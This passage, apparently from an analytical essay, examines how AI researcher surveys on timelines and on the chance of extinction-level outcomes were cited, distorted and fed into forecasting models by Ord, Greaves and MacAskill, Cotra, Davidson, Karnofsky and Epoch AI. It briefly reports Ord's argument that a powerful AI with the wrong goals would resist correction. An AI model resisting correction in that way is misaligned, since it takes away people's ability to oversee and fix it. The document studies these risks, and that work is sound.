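With 259 respondents and a *σ* of 40 years, the independent part of the error shrinks to about 2.5 years, but the shared bias *b* stays the same size. There is good reason to suspect large shared biases in the survey, because the wording of the question shifted whole groups of answers.

Other results suggest that the answers did not come from expert knowledge of trends. The region where respondents had studied as undergraduates predicted their HLMI dates, but seniority and citation count did not. More than half of respondents thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher about the date, although the forecasts varied widely.

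The forecasts also did not move earlier when progress sped up. Alexander wrote that almost everyone agreed AI had advanced much faster than expected in the previous five years. Yet the new HLMI date, 2062 by his count, was later than the 2040 median in Müller and Bostrom's survey. He attributed this to a more mainstream sample and a stricter definition, so the comparison is at most weak evidence.

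The survey team also tried a method that relies less on respondents' foresight. Following the economist Robin Hanson, they asked people how long they had worked in their subfield and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the subfield had covered in that time. If someone has worked for *t* years and the subfield has covered a fraction *f*, the remaining time at constant speed is *t*(1 − *f*)/*f*. For example, if a subfield covered 20% of the distance in 10 years, it would need another 40. Hanson had found that this method produced much later dates than asking directly. But 67% of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, and only 10% said it had been faster in the first half. If that acceleration continued, the constant-speed estimate would be too late.

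Unreliable forecasts weaken the first premise of the case for an early start but strengthen the second, so they do not necessarily weaken the case overall. Their effect depends on whether experts are more likely to predict too early or too late. Dafoe cited a famous forecast that was too late, Wilbur Wright's 1901 statement that people would not fly for fifty years. Wright built the first heavier-than-air plane two years later. Wiblin noted that some experts had thought success at Go was at least a decade away shortly before the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's top professionals in 2016. Both writers picked striking cases after the event, and Wiblin also conceded that many past predictions about technology had been completely wrong.

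80,000 Hours now thinks the experts expected very powerful AI too late. In its current profile, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, first published in July 2025, Cody Fenwick and Zershaaneh Qureshi discuss several surveys of experts and forecasters from 2021 to 2023, then write that evidence since those surveys puts very powerful AI significantly closer than it had seemed. If they are right, an early start is more valuable than the experts' forecasts implied. This is the organisation's own interpretation of recent progress, though, and it had recommended work on the problem throughout.

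### What strategists cite now

Across its editions, the profile has moved away from using expert forecasts as evidence about timing. In 2017 Wiblin cited a survey for the chance of AI within 10 to 20 years. In the 2022 edition, Benjamin Hilton wrote that 80,000 Hours itself expected substantial progress in the next few decades, perhaps to the point where machines outperform people at many or all tasks. Fenwick and Qureshi argue that companies are building systems that can make and carry out longer plans, and they support this with a chart showing that AI systems can complete increasingly long software engineering tasks. They still cite AI Impacts, but they use its 2023 survey for researchers' views on risk and on how much priority safety research should have.

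Alexander (2026) takes a similar approach in *My AI Opinions*. He gives a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His midpoint is 27 years earlier than the survey's 2061, but he sets a lower bar, which is AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs. He starts from what current systems can do, such as answering questions in quantum physics, and lists their remaining weaknesses, including confusion and making things up. For evidence on how those weaknesses may change, he cites a graph by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can handle, and related experiments.

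Such measurements do not rely on untrained forecasters, and each new model adds a data point, but they do not measure the event that the 2016 respondents forecast. To estimate when that event will happen from METR's graph, a strategist has to decide how long a task must be before completing it amounts to doing a job, and whether progress in software will carry over to work such as surgery or retail sales.

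## How the 5% figure entered arguments about extinction risk

The early arrival of human-level AI is a reason to worry only if such AI might do great harm. Respondents to the 2016 survey also estimated this risk, giving a median 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. Reporters in 2017 mostly ignored the figure, but writers on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects) began to cite it. In 2023, a figure from the survey's second round appeared in the opinion pages of the *New York Times*.

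AI Impacts was the first to draw attention to the 5% figure, which Grace called "worthy of special note" in early June 2017. Three weeks later, Grace (2017) charted the answers of 355 researchers in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, with one column per person, because she thought the result would interest people outside forecasting. She wrote that quotations from famous researchers had already shown that worry about AI was no longer a fringe view, but not how common it was. She also warned against reading a pessimistic answer as support for safety research, because someone who expects disaster may think the situation hopeless.

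### Ord's answer to the charge of a fringe view

*The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risks by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, cites the survey in two places. In one, Ord uses the aggregate forecast of a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061 to show when human-level AI might arrive. He warns that these numbers measure what experts find plausible, and concludes only that experts see such AI as "plausible within a decade and more likely than not within a century".

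Ord cites the 5% figure later, in a reply to the computer scientist Oren Etzioni. Etzioni had called the case for existential risk "very much a fringe argument" and claimed that people who work in AI did not share the fears of Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Ord agreed that this would be a good reason for scepticism if it were true. He named researchers who were worried, including Stuart Russell and DeepMind's chief scientist, Shane Legg, then cited the survey to show what other researchers thought. He reported that 70% of respondents agreed with Russell's argument, that 48% wanted society to give safety research more priority, and that half put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. He asked in how many other fields the typical leading researcher would think there was a one in twenty chance of the field's ultimate goal turning out so badly.

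Ord's account of the median is accurate. He kept the words "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" and made clear that the figure divides respondents into halves. He described the respondents less carefully, calling them "top" and "leading" researchers, although the team had invited every author at two conferences and the median respondent had spent six years in the field. He also left out the answer least favorable to his argument, which was that most respondents put a low value on working on Russell's problem now.

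He wrote that the survey "doesn't prove that the risks are real", but that it shows many AI researchers take them seriously. The 5% figure can support this modest claim even if it is a poor forecast, as long as the respondents meant their answers.

A sceptic can use the same figure to argue against the risk. If researchers believed that their work might destroy them, they would presumably stop, so either they don't believe it or they will stop in time. Ord noticed that this argument gets stronger as more researchers acknowledge the risk. He replied that a small minority who don't believe in the danger could still take the final steps, and that a researcher who puts the risk at 10% might accept it if he expected to get most of the benefits.

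A reader later typed out the thirteen pages from Ord's book, posted them on the forum LessWrong under the title *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, and recommended printing them. People could then read Ord's account of the survey without reading his book or the original paper.

### The survey's share of Ord's one in ten

Ord estimated a one in ten chance that AI with the wrong goals will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. His total for all existential risks was about one in six, so AI accounts for 60% of it. He explained that he started from the expert community's overall view, which he took to be about a one in two chance of AI that outperforms people at almost every task within a century. The rest of the estimate follows by division:

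P(catastrophe) = P(such AI this century) × P(catastrophe, given such AI)

1/10 = 1/2 × 1/5

Ord's one in two is a reasonable compromise between the survey's two questions, although he cited only the one on HLMI. The HLMI forecasts suggest a higher chance, since the aggregate reaches 50% after only 45 years and the median respondent under the fixed-probabilities framing gave 90% within 100 years. The forecast for the automation of all jobs (FAOL) is lower, at roughly 40% within a century by linear interpolation between its published points.

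The one in five has no such support. The outcome question asked for almost exactly this quantity, because respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist, and they gave a median of 5% and a mean of 9%. With those numbers in place of Ord's, the risk comes to

1/2 × 0.05 = 2.5%, or 1/2 × 0.09 = 4.5%

The survey question only roughly matches the risk Ord estimates, because an "extremely bad" outcome need not be an existential catastrophe and the question set no deadline. Still, the survey implies a risk between one quarter and one half of Ord's. His estimate is higher because he argues that nobody yet knows how to give a powerful system the right goals, and that such a system would resist correction.

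Ord said that each of his estimates could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three. His range for AI is therefore about 3% to 30%, which includes the 4.5% figure and narrowly excludes the 2.5% figure. He also argued that a risk of one in a hundred would still be a key global priority, so his practical conclusion would hold with either figure in place of his own.

### Greaves and MacAskill's lower number

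The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill wanted a number for a calculation. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) they argue that the most important thing about many decisions today is their effect on the far future, and one of their examples is spending on the safety of superintelligent AI. They cite the survey as evidence of a real risk but calculate with a far smaller one. They assume a 0.1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the coming century, and that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. The spending then reduces the risk by

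0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 0.001%

On their most cautious estimate, the future holds 10¹⁴ lives. Multiplying that by 0.00001 gives a billion lives for $1 billion, or 100 lives per $100. For comparison, they estimate that a charity that distributes malaria bed nets saves about 0.025 lives per $100.

Their 0.1% is modest compared with the survey's 5%. Combining the survey's median with Ord's one in two would have made their estimated benefit 25 times larger. But the survey has no bearing on the other inputs, the number of future lives and the 1% of catastrophes that a billion dollars would prevent. The 1% is probably the weaker of the two, because nobody has ever measured anything like it.

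### What got lost in retelling

Philosophers could keep the survey's qualifications in the text or in a footnote. In shorter versions, several of them disappeared.

People citing the 5% figure shortened "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" to "extinction". In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) explained that the old wording "seemed ambiguous in retrospect", so she had added questions that mentioned extinction explicitly. The medians were 5% and 10%, and she took this as a sign that respondents to the earlier question had not just been using strong language for ordinary disasters. But the new questions also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so they do not isolate extinction either. She was more guarded in the later AI Impacts FAQ, where she warned that shortening the results to "risk of extinction" can mislead and noted that some respondents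 had written in worries about other things.

Retellings also left out the assumption that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist. A respondent who sees a 20% chance that HLMI will ever arrive, and a 5% chance that it would then go extremely badly, puts the risk from it at 1%. The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) was unusual in keeping this condition, although it described HLMI as AI that is smarter than humans. Its claim that "the majority" gave 5% or more was probably also right, since a median of 5% means that at least half did, including everyone who answered exactly 5%.

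People came to treat the median as a shared belief. Gizmodo's headline on the 2023 round said that researchers say there is a 5% chance of extinction, although the article quoted the team's warning that such predictions are not a reliable guide to the truth. A reader would naturally infer that researchers agree on about 5%. In the 2022 round, however, 25% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome a 0% chance and 48% gave it 10% or more, leaving only 27% with an answer in between.

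### From 5% to "half of researchers"

The 48% figure first appeared in Grace's 2022 post, alongside the unchanged median of 5%, and gave writers a more striking way to report the same data. AI Impacts lists ten notable citations of the 2022 survey, five of them in the *New York Times*. One of those five was an essay published on 24 March 2023 by the historian Yuval Noah Harari with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on the harms of digital products.

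In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers to imagine boarding an aeroplane after half the engineers who built it had warned of a 10% chance that it would crash and kill everyone. They then reported that, in a 2022 survey of more than 700 "top academics" and researchers, half saw at least a 10% chance of "human extinction (or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment) from future AI systems". Stuff's *Hold your AI horses, experts warn* (2023) later quoted the sentence giving this result.

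The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, and three of its questions could lie behind that sentence.

| What the 2022 question asked about | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, if HLMI exists | 5% | 48% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | About half at most |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | At least half |

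The essay's number fits the question about control, since a median of 10% means that at least half of the answers were 10% or higher, but its wording fits the broader question about AI advances, which had a median of 5%. Harris seems to have had the control question in mind. In a talk reported in BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go*, he said that 50% of AI researchers saw a 10% or greater chance that "humans go extinct from our inability to control AI". He restored the reference to control but dropped disempowerment.

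The two medians are also inconsistent, because the one for extinction from losing control of AI is higher than the one for extinction from AI in general, which includes it. AI Impacts suggested that the gap might be noise, since different respondents answered each question, or that people may find a specific story more convincing than a general one. The essay used the higher figure and presented it as the answer to the broader question.

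Other writers combined the questions differently. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) took "nearly half" from the outcome question and attached it to the words about extinction and disempowerment. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* is closer to the source. It appears on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. It gives the 48% with the original phrase "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", but describes the respondents as conference attendees rather than authors of papers.

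The aeroplane comparison also has problems. Engineers who built a plane know its parts and have records of earlier crashes, whereas the respondents were guessing about a machine that nobody had designed. A flight ends within hours, but the survey questions had no deadline. A passenger also gains little from any single flight, while the respondents on average gave a 50% probability to good or extremely good outcomes and 31% to bad or extremely bad ones. Still, the comparison would be nearly as persuasive with a number ten times smaller, because hardly anyone would board at a 1% risk either.

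Fact-checkers began examining the claim within weeks. In an April 2023 post subtitled *Fact-checking a widespread claim*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, pointed out that only 162 people had answered the question about control, so "half of AI researchers" meant about 81 people. Sundin referred readers to her post in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, and named Harari, Harris and the physicist Max Tegmark among those who had spread the claim.

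The small count matters less than it seems to because AI Impacts picked the 162 at random, which makes them a fair sample of the 738 respondents, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. However, the 738 were only 17% of the people contacted, and random assignment gives no information about what the other 83% think.

### A median of 5% and a mean of 14%

Using the mean instead of the median changes the figure as much as any change of wording. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, but the mean was 9% in 2016 and 14% in 2022.

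Nine invented respondents show how this happens. Suppose they put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at

0, 0, 1, 5, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 60%

The median is the fifth answer, 5%. The nine answers add up to 126, so the mean is 14%. Four of the nine (44%) were at least 10%, and two (22%) were zero, which is close to the real pattern in 2022. If the highest answer had been 15% instead of 60%, the mean would fall to 9%, as in 2016, and the median would stay at 5%.

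The median can therefore stay the same while the highest estimates change a good deal, or jump when hardly anyone changes their mind. People tend to answer in round numbers, so few answers fall between 5% and 10%. If the two people who said 5% had said 10%, the median would double and the share giving at least 10% would rise from 44% to 67%. Grace suspected something like this in 2022, when she noted that the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10% and that this might explain the odd result for the control question.

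For a calculation like Ord's, the mean is arguably better than the median, because someone who trusts every respondent equally should average their probabilities, which gives the pessimists their full weight. The median better describes a typical researcher. Harari and colleagues were describing researchers, so it was fair to report a share of respondents, but they could just as truthfully have reported that a quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome no chance.

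### Who answers

Kelsey Piper wrote in *Expert survey on AI risk* (2024), a newsletter for Vox, that the 2016 survey was "immediately controversial". Hardly anyone was talking about catastrophe from AI at the time, so people doubted that mainstream researchers could find it plausible, and asked whether the survey team's own worries about extinction had biased the results. Piper thought some scepticism was reasonable, because respondents might not have thought hard about the question and the optimists might not have replied.

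Coverage from 2017 contains little of this controversy. A Slate Star Codex post, for example, described the sample as "a pretty good cross-section of mainstream opinion in the field". Researchers may have argued about the extinction figure in private, or the argument may have grown later, as the figure became better known.

Piper's main reply was that the surveys of 2022 and 2023 gave similar results, which made it hard to believe that the 2016 result was a fluke. This addresses the worry about chance but not the worry about bias, because the same organisation ran all three surveys with nearly the same questions, and a bias in the method would show up each time. Her better argument was that the question of whether AI might kill everyone was in the news by 2023, so few respondents can have been meeting it for the first time.

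Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) reported researchers' complaints about the 2023 round. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some told respondents to assume HLMI would be built, so almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer requests for work from strangers. She suspected that busy senior people do the same, and noted that the team had not included AI ethics conferences. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, linked the survey to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Some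 of the movement's funders have supported AI Impacts.

Grace replied that it was important to know whether AI researchers see extinction as a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. She answered the charge of bias by pointing to her essay of arguments against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct. Dietterich's objection to the assumption about HLMI is right about the outcome question, but the newer question about "future AI advances" doesn't make that assumption and produced the same 5% in 2022. His refusal is harder to dismiss because people who disliked the topic could still leave after seeing the questions, even though the invitation didn't mention risk.

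Grace wrote in June 2017 that three quarters of those who agreed to take the 2016 survey reached the outcome question. If 355 people answered it, about 118 had dropped out by then. In the extreme case, where all of them would have given lower answers than anyone who stayed, the true median would be one third of the way up the list of recorded answers instead of halfway, and could be well below 5%. Most of them probably left for unrelated reasons, such as lack of time. In 2023 about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so dropout is much less of a problem for that year's 5% figure.

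People who never opened the survey are the larger unknown. When AI Impacts announced the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that many medical journals refuse to publish surveys with response rates below 60%, and this one had 15%. She or he also admitted to having cited such results for their rhetorical value, knowing that few readers check the references. Another commenter replied that the size of the bias matters more than the response rate, and tried to estimate it. Let *s* be the share of respondents who give at least 10%, and suppose that such people are *k* times as likely to reply as everyone else. The share among all researchers is then

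*p* = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

With *s* = 40% and *k* = 3, *p* is about 18%. With *k* = 1.5, about the largest gap between demographic groups in the 2023 survey, *p* is 31%. The commenter thought a threefold difference was implausible for a survey presented as being about progress in AI. But even with that difference, nearly one in five researchers would see at least a 10% chance of disaster. The claim about half of researchers would then be wrong, but Ord's claim that the view is not a fringe one would still hold.

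In 2023, respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. This is Grace's strongest reply to the suggestion that committed activists produced the figure. But it also strengthens the objection that the figure may be closer to a first impression than to a judgement, since people who had barely considered the question gave the same answer.

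### What a respondent means by 5%

Dietterich doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and nobody had asked them to justify their numbers. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey never specified how or when AI would cause extinction, or what it would be capable of. He feared that such vague questions draw attention away from harms already happening.

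People have also used the figure as evidence about how researchers behave. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasted the calm tone of machine learning researchers in public with the idea that half of them see a 10% chance that their work will end in existential catastrophe. One commenter suggested that the author was reading too much into the survey's reported probabilities. A respondent can report a 10% probability without believing it firmly enough to change what they do at work.

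Respondents may also be bad at expressing very small chances. Someone who thinks extinction extremely unlikely may write 5% to mean "small, but I don't know". In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace discusses an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues that suggests this may be so. They showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than under the usual format.

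If the survey's 5% shrank by that much, it would be about 1 in 20 million, and Greaves and MacAskill's cautious assumption of 0.1% would become about 20,000 times too high. On their lowest estimate of the future population, $100 spent on AI safety would then save 0.005 lives, fewer than the same money spent on bed nets. On their larger estimates, AI safety would still save more lives.

Grace doubts that respondents who answered 5% meant a much smaller probability. Someone whose real guess is 0.0001% would most naturally enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. If 5% stood for something tiny, the many answers of 10% and 50% would presumably need shrinking too. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, whereas people who had merely misused small probabilities should have corrected themselves on reflection. She adds that, to her knowledge, nobody has replicated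 the experiment's result.

Her first argument fits the 2022 data well, since a quarter of respondents wrote 0%. It is less convincing for people who have no real guess and want a number that sounds low but not dismissive. For them, 5% is a natural choice, and the team cannot tell them apart from people who reached 5% by weighing the evidence.

### Personal odds

Public argument about extinction now also relies on estimates from named people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10% and had written that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". It also cited Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, who has estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction, and Elon Musk, whose estimates have gone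 as high as 20%.

These odds resemble the survey's, but Hubinger's claim is much stronger. It concerns extinction alone, within ten years, whereas the 2016 respondents answered about any extremely bad result of HLMI, at any time. A named person can explain what the number means and defend it, but people who volunteer such numbers in public are a poor guide to what their colleagues think. Grace has defended the surveys on this ground, telling TIME that anyone who looks only at the "loudest five AI researchers on Twitter" will get quite a different picture of the field.

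## The survey as an input and a check in quantitative timeline models

Ord's estimate of the risk from AI began with a one in two chance that AI would outperform people within a century, a figure he based on his impression of expert opinion. Around the same time, researchers at Open Philanthropy began to calculate such probabilities with explicit models. Some forecast transformative AI, which would bring change on the scale of the industrial revolution, and others forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can match people at almost any mental task.

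A modeller can use a survey as an input to a calculation, as a check on a forecast made another way, or as one of the forecasts in a weighted average. An error in the survey does the most harm when the survey is an input, because the error carries through to the result. In a weighted average, the error matters only in proportion to the survey's weight. When the survey is a check, the error leaves the forecast unchanged but gives readers too much or too little confidence in it.

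The best-known comparison of timeline models used the 2016 survey as a check. A later round had a low weight in a mixture.

### What the survey would imply as an input

The simplest way to build a model on the survey is to assume that the chance of human-level AI arriving in any given year, if it has not arrived already, is always the same. If the chance reaches 50% after *m* years, the yearly chance *h* and the chance *P* of arrival within *T* years are

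*h* = 1 − 0.5^(1/*m*)

*P*(*T*) = 1 − 0.5^(*T*/*m*)

The HLMI forecast, for every task, reaches 50% after 45 years, so *h* is about 1.5%. The FAOL forecast, for every occupation, takes 122 years, so *h* is about 0.6%. By 2050, 34 years after the survey, the chance is

1 − 0.5^(34/45) ≈ 41% for HLMI

1 − 0.5^(34/122) ≈ 18% for FAOL

A modeller estimating the probability of advanced AI by 2050 could therefore more than halve the estimate by using the survey's other question.

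The constant rate is a simplification, because the yearly chance should be low while researchers are far from the goal and rise as they get close. The constant-rate curves differ slightly from the survey's own, reaching 10% after 7 years for HLMI and 19 for FAOL, compared with the published 9 and 20.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 report on transformative AI, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy first used biology to estimate how much computation a developer would need to train such a system. A low estimate, based on what a human brain computes over one lifetime, is around 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. The highest, based on all the computation that evolution needed to produce the brain, is around 10⁵². Other estimates start from the number of connections in the brain or the amount of information in the human genome. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Cotra spread 90% of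 her probability over these estimates and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

She then estimated how much computation a developer could afford in each future year. This depends on how fast hardware gets cheaper, how fast better algorithms reduce the computation needed, and how much companies are willing to spend. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is roughly the chance that a developer could afford the required computation by then.

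None of these steps relies on a researcher's guess about the date, yet Cotra's median was 2052, only nine years before the survey's 50% date for HLMI.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the anchors span 28 orders of magnitude and Cotra chose how much weight to give each one. A modeller with that much freedom can unintentionally end up near a date that already seemed reasonable to her. Cotra wrote in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released the report, that the quantitative estimates were "very much in flux".

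People's forecasts can still serve as inputs to a model like this one. In the XPT, a forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) estimated some of the quantities Cotra had estimated. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* put their answers into her model and found a 3% chance that the computation needed for transformative AI would be attainable by 2030. Cotra's inputs gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI by the same year. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060.

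They estimated separate quantities, whereas the 2016 respondents estimated the final date. Separate quantities are more useful to a modeller, who can replace one without changing the rest and check some against data within a few years.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, ignored evidence about how close researchers were to AGI. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and had since learned only how much effort people were putting into developing AGI and that they had not yet succeeded.

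He started from Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for estimating the chance of an event from past trials. After *n* failures and no successes, the rule puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(*n* + 2). With one trial a year and 64 failed years by 2020, that is 1/66, or about 1.5%. Over the sixteen years to 2036, the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI.

Davidson rejected this result because the rule also implies a 50% chance that researchers would have built AGI in their first year of trying, and a 91% chance within ten years. He replaced the 50% with a "first-trial probability" that the modeller chooses. If that probability is 1/*N*, the expected chance on the next trial after *n* failures is

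E(*p*) = 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*)

Here *v* is the number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson preferred a *v* of about 1 and a first-trial probability of 1/300, so his estimate for the next year was 1/(300 + 64), or about 0.27%.

He based the 1/300 on comparisons with other projects. For example, he listed 11 major achievements of science and engineering, with a median completion time of 75 years, and estimated how often technology had transformed work and society. He also used AI Impacts data on famous mathematical conjectures, which had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year. He considered this comparison the least informative because proving a conjecture is probably not much like building AGI.

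Counting only calendar years gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson also defined trials by growth in the total number of researcher-years, which gives 8%, and by growth in the computation used to train AI systems, which gives 15%. He gave each of the three versions a starting weight of 30%, and gave the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI can never be built. A rough sum is

0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.3 × 15% = 8.1%

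This is very close to his central estimate of 8%. His full calculation also shifts the weights to account for the failure so far, and allows for some chance that serious effort began only in 2000. He found estimates from 1% to 18% plausible.

Davidson based his inputs on historical comparisons and judgement. Using the survey's dates would have defeated his purpose, because respondents drew on the kind of inside knowledge he wanted to leave out. Katja Grace was one of about twenty people he thanked for comments.

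Comparing the two shows how optimistic the HLMI forecast is. Its constant rate of 1.5% a year equals the figure from Laplace's rule, which Davidson considered much too high. In his calendar-year version, no first-trial probability below 50% reproduces it. The FAOL rate of 0.6% corresponds to a first-trial probability of about 1/110, just inside his preferred range of 1/1000 to 1/100. The HLMI forecast's optimism is more surprising because Davidson's AGI only has to handle mental work, so it should arrive before a machine that can do every task.

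### Karnofsky's comparison

In 2021, Holden Karnofsky set the 2016 survey beside the two models in a table in *AI Timelines*, then gave his own probabilities for transformative AI. The last row below, which is not in his table, shows the survey's FAOL forecast, using the published 10% for 2036 and the constant rate for the later years.

| Forecast | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
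| 2016 survey, HLMI | About 20% | About 50% | About 70% |
| Cotra's biological anchors | More than 10% | About 50% (by 2055) | About 80% |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own estimate | More than 10% | About 50% | About two thirds |
| 2016 survey, FAOL | 10% | About 22% | About 38% |

Karnofsky used the survey as a check on his own probabilities. He wrote that they "aren't too far off from what AI researchers seem to predict" and concluded that they did not contradict any expert consensus. The HLMI row supports this modest claim.

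Karnofsky mentioned in the table that "slightly differently phrased questions", which a minority of respondents had answered, gave much later estimates, but he did not include those estimates. Including them changes the result of the check. The forecast for full automation of labour (FAOL) is closer to Davidson's probabilities than to Cotra's in all three years, and by 2060 it is less than half of Karnofsky's own estimate. A reader who saw only that row might conclude that researchers disagreed with him. A later reanalysis of the survey data, quoted at length in Grilo's *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (2025), also favours later dates.

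Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close AGI is, so the difference between his forecast and the survey's roughly measures how much that evidence moved the respondents. His 8% chance of AI by 2036 is odds of 0.087, and the survey's 20% is odds of 0.25, so the respondents' knowledge of the field would have to multiply the odds suggested by history alone by about 2.9. With the survey's FAOL figure of 10%, the factor is only 1.3. The definitions differ, so these factors are crude, but the FAOL figure suggests that the respondents' knowledge of the field made little difference to their forecast.

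Karnofsky put little trust in the respondents. He thought there were signs that they had not considered the question very hard, and he disagreed with relying on AI researchers alone. He compared this to asking solar energy or oil companies to forecast climate change, since these companies understand part of the problem, but forecasting differs from building the technology. He also disclosed that he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which had produced many of the reports in his table.

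Cotra's date has since lost support, and the survey's date would not have helped anyone foresee this. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander praised her for anticipating the AI boom, but wrote that a forecast centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". He put the current range of opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s, and said that later dates come mostly from people who expect current methods to fail. If he is right, the two forecasts that Karnofsky checked against each other were both too late.

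### Growth and takeoff

Karnofsky's table also includes Davidson's report on explosive growth, which Davidson defined as the world economy growing by more than 30% a year. Davidson asked whether economic theory and history make explosive growth too unlikely to take seriously. According to Karnofsky, he concluded that economic considerations are no good reason to dismiss transformative AI this century, and that on one plausible view sufficiently advanced AI would cause explosive growth.

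The survey cannot settle that question, because its dates are estimates of when the technology will be feasible, and output depends on how many machines firms build and use. An economist who used 2061 as the start of an AI-driven boom would therefore have to add an estimate of the delay between feasibility and widespread use.

Davidson's later work on takeoff speeds concerns how quickly AI would go from doing a modest share of cognitive work to doing all of it. Like Cotra, he used computation and spending to estimate a date. A modeller could have checked a fast takeoff against the survey's median 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI. The check would have been weak because the respondents had no more experience of such a transition than the modeller.

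### A small weight in a mixture

In 2023, Epoch AI reviewed ten timeline forecasts and asked its staff how much they trusted each one. It averaged the forecasts from explicit models separately from those based on judgement. Among the models, Cotra's biological anchors received half the weight and Davidson's semi-informative priors 28%.

The survey was among the judgement-based forecasts. Epoch AI used the 2022 round and gave it the lowest weight in the group.

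| Judgement-based forecast | Weight | Chance of advanced AI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | 0.40 | 60% |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting platform | 0.23 | 63% |
| Cotra's updated personal forecast | 0.17 | 60% |
| Karnofsky's forecast | 0.12 | 44% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 0.08 | 40% |

Epoch AI combined the probabilities by converting each one, *p*, into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), raising the odds to the power of that probability's weight, and multiplying the results. For 2050, this gives odds of about 1.34, or 57%. Removing the survey and scaling up the other weights gives 59%. Replacing the survey's 40% with the 18% from the 2016 FAOL example gives 55%, so at this weight the choice of survey question hardly matters, even though it more than halved the constant-rate forecast.

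The survey may have had slightly more influence than its weight suggests. Karnofsky had seen the 2016 results when he set out his own forecast, which Epoch AI counted separately. Cotra's personal forecast also used the same model as her report. Because some of these forecasts draw on others, the five rows contain less independent information than five unrelated forecasts would.

Epoch AI's staff estimated how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated on AI timelines. They ranked the survey below forecasters with a published track record, although it had many more participants. Epoch AI also warned that people who expected early dates might have been more willing to reply to the survey.

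### Answers that modellers left unused

Some questions in the 2016 survey look better suited to a model than its headline forecasts do. In these, respondents considered how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade if one of its inputs had been smaller. Each person saw three of the five versions, and 59 to 71 people answered each one.

According to AI Impacts, the median respondent expected 30% less progress with half as much researcher effort, and 40% less with half the funding or half the effort on training data. The median respondent expected 50% less if algorithms had progressed half as much, or if hardware costs had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20.

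Timeline modellers seem to have ignored these answers. Davidson, for example, chose equal starting weights for researcher effort and computation by intuition. Splitting the same 60% in proportion to the survey's answers, 50 for hardware and 30 for researchers, would have raised the rough sum above only from 8.1% to 8.6%.

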